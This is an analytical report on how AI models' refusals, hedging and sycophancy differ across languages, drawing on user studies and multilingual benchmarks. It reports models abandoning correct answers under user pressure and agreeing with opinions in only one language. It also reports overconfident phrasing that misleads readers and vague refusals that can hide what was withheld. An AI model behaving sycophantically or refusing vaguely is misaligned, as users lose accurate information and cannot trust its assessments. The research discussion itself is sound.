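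Zheng and colleagues call the vague answer "partial compliance" and recommend it as the best way to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with honesty, since its appeal may depend on users not noticing what the model has held back. It would also conflict with the instruction in Claude's constitution to avoid deliberate vagueness. The study doesn't prove that participants were misled, however, because they rated how far the chatbot had complied and weren't asked whether it had refused. Many of the requests were also ordinary questions such as "How do vaccines work?", to which even a general answer is useful, whereas a vague answer about where a classmate lives would be useless.

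User satisfaction is a poor guide to good refusals for another reason. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 responses. Some responses were true, some were false and, for most participants, some were refusals due to a lack of reliable information rather than a safety concern. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate. A developer that trained a model to maximise satisfaction would risk teaching it to give a wrong answer when it should refuse.

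Nahar and colleagues also found that explanations made refusals more satisfying only when refusals were rare. If the same holds for safety refusals, better wording won't do much to satisfy users of a language in which a model refuses too often. The developer would have to reduce over-refusals first.

Studies comparing how people in different countries receive an AI's refusals are hard to find. Zheng and colleagues warn that their American results may not hold in other cultures. The nearest evidence from Japan comes from Tenzer and colleagues, who had 50 native speakers rate the tone of work e-mails that GPT-4.5 had translated from English. The e-mails included refusals, requests, apologies and other delicate messages. Telling the model about Japanese business norms could make the translations more culturally appropriate. But the e-mails came from a human colleague, and although participants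 also said whether they would comply, they did not say whether they had understood a refusal. Developers still have no good evidence on whether Japanese users prefer an indirect refusal from a model, or how often they would miss one.

### The same refusal in two wordings

A model declining to look up the classmate's address might write: "I can't look up your classmate's home address because sharing it could put them in danger. I can help you write a message for the alumni association to forward."

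A softer version might read: "It's lovely that you want to get back in touch. I'm sorry, but because sharing a home address could put your classmate in danger, I can't look it up. If you like, I can help you write a message for the alumni association to forward."

Both refusals give the same decision, reason and offer. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, both are explicit and give an ethical reason. The second adds a friendly opening and an apology, and puts the reason before the refusal. A judge that checks only the first sentence might miss the second refusal, but a person who reads to the end should recognize it.

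Suppose the model drops "I can't look it up" and writes only that home addresses are sensitive and that alumni associations often forward messages. It still hasn't given out the address, but the user has to infer that it won't. Some users will take the answer as a suggestion and ask for the address again.

In Japanese, a model can be very polite and still refuse explicitly: 申し訳ございませんが、ご住所をお調べすることはできません。 This sentence opens with a formal apology and uses a humble form of "look up", but it ends with *dekimasen*, "cannot". Ending it with *muzukashii desu*, "is difficult", would be gentler, but the user would have to infer the refusal.

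*Dekimasen* is the safer default until a developer has tested both versions on Japanese readers. The apology and the humble verb already show respect, and Yasui's Japanese students were no less likely than the Americans to say outright that they couldn't help. If the tests show that readers understand *muzukashii desu* just as reliably and prefer it, the developer can switch without changing what the model refuses.

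## Whether the same hedge tells every reader the same thing

A model can soften a refusal without changing what the user learns, as long as the user still recognises it as a refusal. Hedges are harder to adapt because they show how reliable an answer is. From "The pharmacy is probably open on Sunday", a user learns both that it is likely to be open and that there is reason to phone first. If the usual translation of "probably" sounds more or less certain than the English word, using it changes the substance of the answer.

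### Five languages, three models

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) is the main study of this problem. It tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each model answered the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions three times in each language. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

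Models rarely indicate how certain they are unless prompted to, so each prompt included ten sample answers, half confident and half doubtful. Three annotators per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. Ratings of 1 or 2 counted as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 or 7 as strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings labelled Llama's answers.

The ratings show that literal translation does not reliably preserve a hedge's strength. Annotators rated "I think it's X" as moderate in French and German, but its closest Japanese equivalent, *X da to omou*, as weak. They rated "It is likely X" as moderate in English, but *Es ist wahrscheinlich X* as weak in German. However, different people rated each language, and agreement among them was only moderate in English and lower in Mandarin, so some of these differences may come from the annotators.

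GPT-4o expressed certainty and doubt in broadly the way linguists have reported for speakers of each language. In Japanese, 59% of these expressions were weak. In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English.

Rathi and colleagues define overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers (such as those that say "I'm certain") that are wrong. GPT-4o's overconfidence rate was 11% in English, 15–16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

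Part of this gap exists because GPT-4o was less accurate in the other languages. It answered 81% of the questions correctly in English and 76% in Mandarin, so if it had chosen its phrases at random, about 19% of its strongly worded answers would have been wrong in English and 24% in Mandarin. Readers could therefore learn something from its confident phrases in both languages, though slightly less in Mandarin. German readers could learn nothing from the larger Llama model's confident phrases, because it was wrong on 66% of its strongly worded German answers, the same as its error rate on German questions overall.

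These comparisons are rough because GPT-4o often didn't follow the instruction to say how sure it was. It did so in 77% of its Japanese answers but only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones, and the researchers left out the other answers.

### The same readers in two languages

To find out how people respond to these phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 people fluent in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each language, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". The participant then chose whether to use the answer or look it up later.

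Participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. The researchers suggest that readers expect hedges in Japanese and so give them less weight as signs of doubt. If so, the extra hedges GPT-4o used in Japanese did little to protect its readers.

The researchers also estimated the risk that a reader would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounded certain. They multiplied the overconfidence rate by the share of strongly worded answers that participants chose to use. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

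| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers that readers used | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was about 1.5 times the risk in English. But this figure covers only strongly worded answers, and most of GPT-4o's Japanese phrases were weak. Japanese readers might therefore see confident errors less often than English readers, but be more likely to believe each one.

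The explanation is also uncertain. Participants relied more on Japanese answers of every strength, and discounting hedges alone would not explain why they relied more on the confident ones. They may have trusted the AI more in Japanese. Since the same people read both languages, the gap can't be due to Japanese speakers being more trusting than English speakers.

Hedges can work well in English. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in English with phrases from 2023 models. Participants chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers and relied on nearly 90% of those that sounded certain. They relied just as heavily on plain answers with no expression of confidence, such as "It's Nouakchott". Unless asked to express their confidence, the models did so in only about 5% of their answers. Perfecting a model's Japanese hedges would therefore achieve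 little if the model seldom hedged when it should.

### What 70% sounds like

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes its reports in six languages, has long used words such as "likely" instead of figures such as "70% chance". In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked students and park visitors in Britain and China what probabilities these words suggested. Both Chinese groups gave the IPCC's Chinese version of "likely" a median of only 50%. The IPCC's Chinese phrase for "unlikely" literally means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave it a probability of zero.

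*Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) found a similar gap. It asked 250 native speakers of five languages to show what a phrase meant by colouring squares in a 10-by-10 grid. The Mandarin terms for "probable", "likely" and "probably" came out 22 to 25 points below the English ones. But the Mandarin for "highly likely" came out 13 points above the English, so a developer can't correct for the difference by making every Mandarin phrase stronger.

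Some of these gaps depend on the translators' choices. The French and German versions of "likely" were *possible* and *möglich*, which are closer to the English "possible", and they came out 20 and 26 points lower. A better translation might have closed much of the gap.

A points game shows how such misreadings affect what people do. In one that Zhou and colleagues used, a player gains a point for relying on a correct answer, loses a point for relying on a wrong one, and scores nothing for looking it up. If the chance that an answer is right is p, relying on it earns on average

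p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose a model is 70% sure of a museum's opening time and answers 70% of such questions correctly. Suppose also that a reader gains a point for relying on a right answer, loses a point for relying on a wrong one, and scores zero for looking it up. An English reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% will rely on the model and gain 40 points over 100 similar questions. A Chinese reader who takes its translation to mean 50% expects to gain nothing by relying on the model. If that reader looks up every answer, they score zero and don't benefit from what the model knows.

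Suppose a reader asks whether two medicines are safe together, and relying on the answer gains one point if it is right and loses four if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average score from relying on it is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 80%. An English reader who understands that the model is 70% sure will check with a pharmacist. A Japanese reader might take *to omou* ("I think") as politeness and assume that the model is 90% sure. That reader will rely on the answer, expecting to gain 50 points over 100 such questions, but will lose 50 on average.

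The 90% figure is invented, but it shows why the Chinese reader needs a more confident phrase while the Japanese reader needs a plainer warning. A developer that told its model to hedge more in every language except English would help the Japanese reader but harm the Chinese reader.

### Matching the effect on the reader

A rule that would cover both cases is that readers in every language should come away with the same idea of how likely an answer is to be right, and that idea should match how often such answers are right. Copying the effect that a phrase has in English isn't enough. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, English readers relied on confident phrases even though 47% of the models' confident answers were wrong. Phrases that had the same effect in French would mislead French readers too.

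Under this rule, people who want identical behaviour shouldn't require a model to use equivalent words, or even to hedge equally often, in every language. A model that knows less in Mandarin than in English should express doubt more often in Mandarin, and an auditor who counted the extra hedges as a fault would be penalising the model for honesty.

Following local custom can mislead people too. If a model ends its Japanese answers with *to omou* whether it is 60% or 95% sure, because people often do, readers can't use the phrase to decide which answers to check. The model could keep the customary ending and state its doubt separately, for example by adding that it could not confirm the answer and that the user should ask a pharmacist.

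The middle position already requires certainty to stay the same across languages. OpenAI's localization rule could reasonably cover it too, since "this is safe" and "this is probably safe" differ in substance. As with softened refusals, a developer has to test on readers of each language whether a hedge conveys the same certainty, either by asking how likely they think each answer is to be right or by watching whether they check it.

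A model has to adapt its hedges to both the language and the individual reader. In the bilingual experiment, the same person relied on an AI to different degrees in Japanese and in English, so even a model with complete information about that person would have to take the language into account. Speakers of one language also disagree about what a phrase means. Among the students in the IPCC study, the middle half of the estimates for a phrase spanned 26 points on average in China and 13 in Britain, so a phrase that suits the average Chinese reader will still mislead many others.

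A developer could also apply this test to broader differences in manner by checking whether readers end up equally well informed. For example, Claude leans toward candor in Dutch and toward execution in Indonesian.

### Newer models and other languages

Rathi and colleagues tested models from 2024, and direct replications on 2026 models are hard to find. The closest comparison comes from Won and Hu, who counted tentative words in models' advice on personal relationships. They had models write the advice in 12 languages and then translate it into English. Claude Opus 4.6's advice was about half a standard deviation less tentative when translated from another language than when written in English, and the drop for GPT-5.5 was a third of a standard deviation. Two of the Gemma 4 models were very slightly more tentative in other languages.

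Across all eight models, the drop was largest for Japanese, Korean and Chinese taken together. This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's heavy hedging in Japanese, but some hedges may have disappeared in translation, and advice about a boyfriend differs from an answer to an exam question. The results suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a new model hedges in the same pattern as GPT-4o.

The evidence on low-resource languages, those with less training text, concerns the confidence that models calculate or state as a number, not the phrases they use. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in these languages, even when the training included no text in them. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found a wider gap between models' confidence and their accuracy in low-resource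 languages than in high-resource ones, averaging 27 points against 17 in one comparison.

Some evidence points the other way. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) found that models judging how hard texts were to read reported slightly less confidence when the texts were not in English (0.77, compared with 0.81). But they rarely reported low confidence even on Greek textbooks, where they did badly. When a model's confidence estimate is wrong, rewording the hedge won't give readers an accurate one.

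Developers can't safely use models in place of human readers to test phrases. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 what probability it would assign to 17 expressions in English and Chinese. Most of its answers differed little between the languages, although people's readings of several such expressions differ by 20 points or more. GPT-4's largest difference was 40 points, for "we doubt", possibly because 怀疑, a common Chinese word for "doubt", can also mean "suspect". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions.

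### Adding a number

A model can avoid some of these problems by giving a number along with the phrase. The psychologist David Budescu proposed this to the IPCC, with "Likely (65%–75%)" as an example. He argued that the format would help communication across languages and suit both readers who prefer words and those who prefer numbers (Budescu, 2016). Fordham University reports that when Budescu and colleagues tested words with numbers in 24 countries, readers in different languages agreed more about what the statements meant. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the share of readers who understood them as the IPCC intended.

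Stating confidence as a percentage would be useful when someone asks about medicines, but tiresome in a chat about what to cook. It can also make a guess look like a measurement, so a developer should have a model give percentages only in languages and subjects where tests show that answers marked "70%" are right about 70% of the time. Elsewhere, the model can say what it is unsure of and how the user could check.

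## Where politeness to the user turns into agreement with the user

A well-chosen hedge shows users how reliable an answer is, but it doesn't help if the model has changed the answer to please them. Someone who asks for feedback on a business plan might get warm encouragement in one language and a list of problems in another. These answers differ only in manner if the warm one also mentions the problems, but if it leaves out a serious one, the model has been sycophantic. Measuring a model's warmth in each language therefore doesn't show how sycophantic it is, and researchers have used different methods to study warmth and sycophancy.

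### Warmth and deference in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) reports how Claude's manner varies in everyday use. The study covers 309,815 conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as advice about a new job. It includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

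Anthropic started with 3,307 values that its earlier research had found in Claude's responses, and grouped those with similar meanings by hand into 339. Claude then labelled each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. It also labelled the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

The researchers reduced the many labels to four scales, which Anthropic calls axes. They used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique that finds which values tend to appear together. Responses that showed warmth, for example, often showed encouragement too, but less often showed accuracy.

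| Axis | What the two ends mean | Languages nearest each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Positivity and care for the user, or accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
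| Candor or execution | Openness about uncertainty and errors, or a polished, confident answer | Dutch; Indonesian |

People who write in Arabic may ask about different things from people who write in English, or be warmer themselves. Anthropic therefore adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the user's own values. The adjustment can't remove every difference between users, because two requests for feedback on a business plan can have the same labels even if one plan is much better.

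Claude's behaviour varied across languages most in warmth and candor, and less in deference and depth. Language therefore seems to affect how encouraging Claude is more than how far it accommodates what people want. This is only partly reassuring, because some behaviour on the warmth axis comes close to sycophancy. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude showed warmth through polite language, humour and affirmation of people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it showed rigor by challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. Omitting a correction may change Claude's verdict on a plan in a way that adding a joke does not.

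A language's average position on the axis doesn't show whether Claude gave more praise or made fewer corrections. But The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that warmth and rigor tended to displace each other, whereas depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation. Warmer conversations were therefore usually less rigorous, though they may still have told users everything they needed to know.

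For a sense of scale, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference on the deference axis and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be more deferential than a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. Anthropic describes such differences as small next to the variation between conversations. All four axes together capture only 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments.

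The labels are another weakness because, according to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6 assigned them and was also one of the models under study. It might label a customary Arabic courtesy as warmth when an Arabic speaker would hardly notice it. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

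### One business plan in Hindi and in Russian

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of the plan's quality because Claude framed its assessment differently. Anthropic uses the example to illustrate what the results could mean and did not test it.

Suppose the plan is for a bakery that expects to sell 400 loaves a day but has an oven that can bake only 150. In Russian, Claude might begin by saying that the plan cannot work with this oven. In Hindi, it might first praise the recipes and the location, then say the same thing about the oven. Both bakers would know they need a bigger oven or a smaller sales target, so the verdict is the same in both languages. It would be different if the Hindi answer left out the problem with the oven.

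A Hindi answer is harder to judge when it praises the plan at length and suggests, near the end, that the baker "may also wish to look at oven capacity". The answer mentions the flaw, but the baker could take it for a detail. But a reader who expects praise may discount it, much as Japanese readers seem to discount hedges, and recognise the remark about the oven as the main message. The developer has to ask Hindi readers what they think is wrong with the plan and how serious it is, because counting compliments can't show how they understood the answer.

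Anthropic has measured what Claude expressed. It proposes interviewing users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, but has not yet done so. It says it isn't sure how much of the variation between languages is desirable. Some of it may follow each language's conversational norms, but Claude may also match its intended behaviour less closely in certain languages, perhaps because there is less training data in them or because that data contains more of one kind of writing, such as professional documents.

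Anthropic thinks that deciding how Claude's values should vary by language would require weighing the views of each language's speakers. Those views should count heavily in deciding how warm Claude is. They are a less reliable guide to whether Claude should mention the oven, because people often like being agreed with in the moment. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred false answers to refusals.

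### Agreeing with an opinion in only one language

Direct tests of sycophancy are less realistic than Anthropic's conversations, but they can use the same prompt in every language. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (March 2026), Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. They told three models that a friend held each opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts into five languages and classified the answers. The table shows how often each model agreed.

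| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

Claude and GPT agreed most often in Arabic, and Gemini in French and Chinese. But agreement can rise because a model takes sides more often. In English, Claude was neutral on 328 of the 353 opinions, agreed with 11 and disagreed with 14. In Arabic, it agreed with 73 and disagreed with 96. Claude was much less neutral in Arabic, but when it took a side, it agreed about as often as in English (43% of the time, compared with 44%). GPT-4o mini was more inclined to agree in Arabic, where it disagreed with none of the opinions, compared with 39 in English.

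Aldahlawi and colleagues also introduced a measure called language-exclusive sycophancy, which is the number of opinions that a model agrees with in one language while disagreeing or staying neutral in the other five. The count was 35 opinions (10%) for Claude, 109 (31%) for Gemini and 118 (33%) for GPT. Arabic was the language of agreement in 28 of Claude's cases and 74 of GPT's, while Chinese was in 51 of Gemini's. English was in at most two cases for any model.

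The measure helps an auditor find specific prompts where changing the language changes the answer, which average agreement rates can hide. However, it does not count an opinion that a model agrees with in both Arabic and Chinese but in no other language. A language with a close relative in the test, such as Spanish with Portuguese, may also produce fewer exclusive cases.

The test probably did not measure sycophancy. The opinions belonged to a friend, so a model that wanted to please the user had no clear reason to agree with them. A model could also endorse some of them on their merits, such as the opinion that men and women should have equal rights. A sycophantic model would agree with an opinion from one user and with its opposite from another. The exclusive agreements in Arabic were mainly with anti-feminist and anti-abortion opinions, which looks more like a model taking a particular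 position in Arabic than agreeing with everybody.

*Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) makes that explanation more plausible. Wang had 11 models write supposedly neutral passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, and measured where each passage fell between the arguments for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, and the models shifted in similar ways. If the position a model treats as neutral changes with the language, the opinions it agrees with will change too, whoever holds them.

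### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy is easier to identify when a question has a known answer. If a model gives a correct answer and then drops it because the user objects, it has done so for no good reason. If its first answer was wrong, it may not know the right one. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026), published in October, presents a test that separates these cases.

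Three models answered the same 200 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Half the questions were about common misconceptions and half were on academic and professional subjects. The user then put pressure on the models in four ways: saying that the answer was incorrect, saying that most people disagreed, expressing doubt, or pleading that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered. The user never gave a reason or suggested another answer. The table shows the results for the academic and professional questions, averaged over languages and types of pressure.

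| Model | Right, kept its answer | Right, changed it | Wrong, changed it | Wrong, kept its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 32.1% | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.6% | 28.2% | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.9% | 18.6% | 14.1% | 6.4% |

Pokharel and Agrawal count only the second column as true sycophancy. Counting every changed answer would put Llama's rate at 74%, but more than half of those changes began with a wrong answer. Across all three models, about 40–45% of the changes from a wrong answer ended at the right one, so a model that never reconsidered would leave more wrong answers uncorrected.

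A correct answer can be a lucky guess. Llama answered about half of the academic and professional questions correctly. If it could reliably answer a third of them and guessed among four options on the rest, it would get half right, and a third of its correct answers would be guesses. Abandoning one of those guesses shows instability rather than suppressed knowledge. This matters less for GPT-5.4 mini, which got about 80% right.

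The language in which a model gave up the most correct answers differed from model to model. On the academic and professional questions, Qwen gave up 63% in English but only 25% in Japanese, its lowest rate, even though it was most accurate in English and least accurate in Japanese. Llama gave up the most in Russian (73%). GPT-5.4 mini gave up the most in Japanese (30%) and the least in Spanish (14%), but on the questions about misconceptions it gave up the most in English and the least in Russian. Qwen's low rate in Japanese is hard to explain if models learned deference from Japanese manners.

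The way a user objects could matter more than the language they use. GPT-5.4 mini gave up 48% of its correct answers on academic and professional subjects when the user flatly said the answer was incorrect, but only 14–18% under the other kinds of pressure. Although Pokharel and Agrawal used translations of the same objections in every language, in everyday use speakers of one language may say "That is incorrect" where speakers of another would ask "Are you sure?" A model like this one would then yield more often to the blunter group.

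Adding a prompt instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement reduced true sycophancy in GPT-5.4 mini by 14–16 percentage points but barely helped Llama. Asking a model to translate the question into English, reason in English and then reply in the original language worked better, with reductions of 16–34 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning with no mention of English worked almost as well, and Qwen improved most from reasoning in English although English was its most sycophantic language. The gains therefore probably came mostly from the reasoning itself, so they are weak evidence for using English as the standard for every language.

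### Languages that models barely know

Pokharel and Agrawal tested only languages with plenty of training text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) tested six open models in 38 languages. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The prompts covered 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and two volunteers for each language checked the translations.

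The models did not write anything in this test. For every prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that endorsed the user's premise and another that refused or disagreed, and calculated how probable the model found each of them:

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply made up of N tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. P is the probability the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by N keeps replies from scoring lower just because they are longer. If the agreeing reply scores −1.2 and the disagreeing one −1.5, the test counts the case as sycophantic because the agreeing reply scores higher, even if the model would never have written either.

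The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply. The least-covered group is five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | Five least-covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
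| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models preferred the agreeing reply most often in the least-covered languages, and the effect was no weaker on dangerous topics. Qwen's rate rose by 19.8 points between the high-resource and least-covered languages on topics such as illegal activities, and by 18.2 points on harmless ones. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply for more than 70% of the prompts on dangerous topics.

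The method can't fully separate a model's preferences from its fluency, although Shah and colleagues argue that it does. A model that understood neither reply might pick each about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are close to 50%. The models may therefore have been losing the ability to tell agreement from disagreement rather than becoming more inclined to agree. That would also explain why the topic made so little difference. Rates above 70% are harder to explain as random choice, though a model may favour whichever reply uses more familiar words in a language it barely knows.

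Sarvam-M's results suggest that training can close the gap. The model had extra training in Indian languages and did slightly better in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than in the high-resource one. Its rate nearly tripled in languages outside its training.

The researchers also blame tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, because sycophancy was generally higher in languages whose words they split into many tokens. They call this causal evidence, but the same languages also have little training text, which could explain the sycophancy instead. Their measure also counts the tokens between spaces. Khmer, Lao and Burmese do not normally put a space after every word, so the measure exaggerates how finely the tokenizers split words in the languages that did worst.

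### Is any language consistently worse?

No widely used language was worst for every model. English had some of the lowest agreement rates in the March study, but Qwen gave up the most correct answers in English in October. All six models that Shah and colleagues tested did worst in the least-covered languages, but those models are small, and poor comprehension may explain much of the result.

Claude's behavior in Arabic deserves a closer look because Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with opinions most often in Arabic, and Anthropic found newer Claude models most deferential in Arabic too. But Haiku also disagreed far more in Arabic than in English, and Anthropic's deference axis measures accommodation, which is often appropriate. Neither result shows that Claude tells Arabic speakers falsehoods to please them. None of the three direct tests included the Claude models in Anthropic's study, so there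 is no direct evidence on whether their warmth in Hindi comes with more sycophancy.

### Telling the user about the flaw

A developer can tell politeness from agreement by checking whether the user still learns about a flaw, however gently the model reports it. Claude's Hindi answer can be as warm as its readers like, provided it tells the baker that the oven is too small for the plan to work.

To test this, a developer could write plans with known flaws, ask the model for feedback in each language, and have native speakers read the answers. The readers would list the problems they noticed, say how serious each was, and decide whether they would go ahead with the plan. If Hindi readers noticed the oven as often as Russian readers and took it as seriously, the extra praise would be harmless. If they missed it, the model would need plainer wording in Hindi, even if those readers had enjoyed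 the answer more.

When a user objects to a correct answer, the model can thank them for checking or apologise for a confusing explanation, but it should keep the answer unless the user offers a reason or the model finds a mistake. It should be as willing to change its answer in Arabic as in English, and for the same reasons.

A user may also ask for less than a full assessment. If the baker wants only the spelling corrected, Claude should correct it and leave matters of taste alone, which is ordinary deference. It should still add a sentence about the oven, because avoiding a mistake that could ruin the business matters more to the baker than keeping strictly to the request.

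Even in settings where a younger person would never criticise an elder's plan, a model usually has less reason to stay silent than a young relative does. Someone who wants models to follow local culture might object, and saying nothing is the least threatening option in Brown and Levinson's ranking. But a relative who stays silent can hope that somebody else will speak up, or can raise the matter later through an uncle. A model usually has no family member to go through, and the baker may sign the lease that afternoon.
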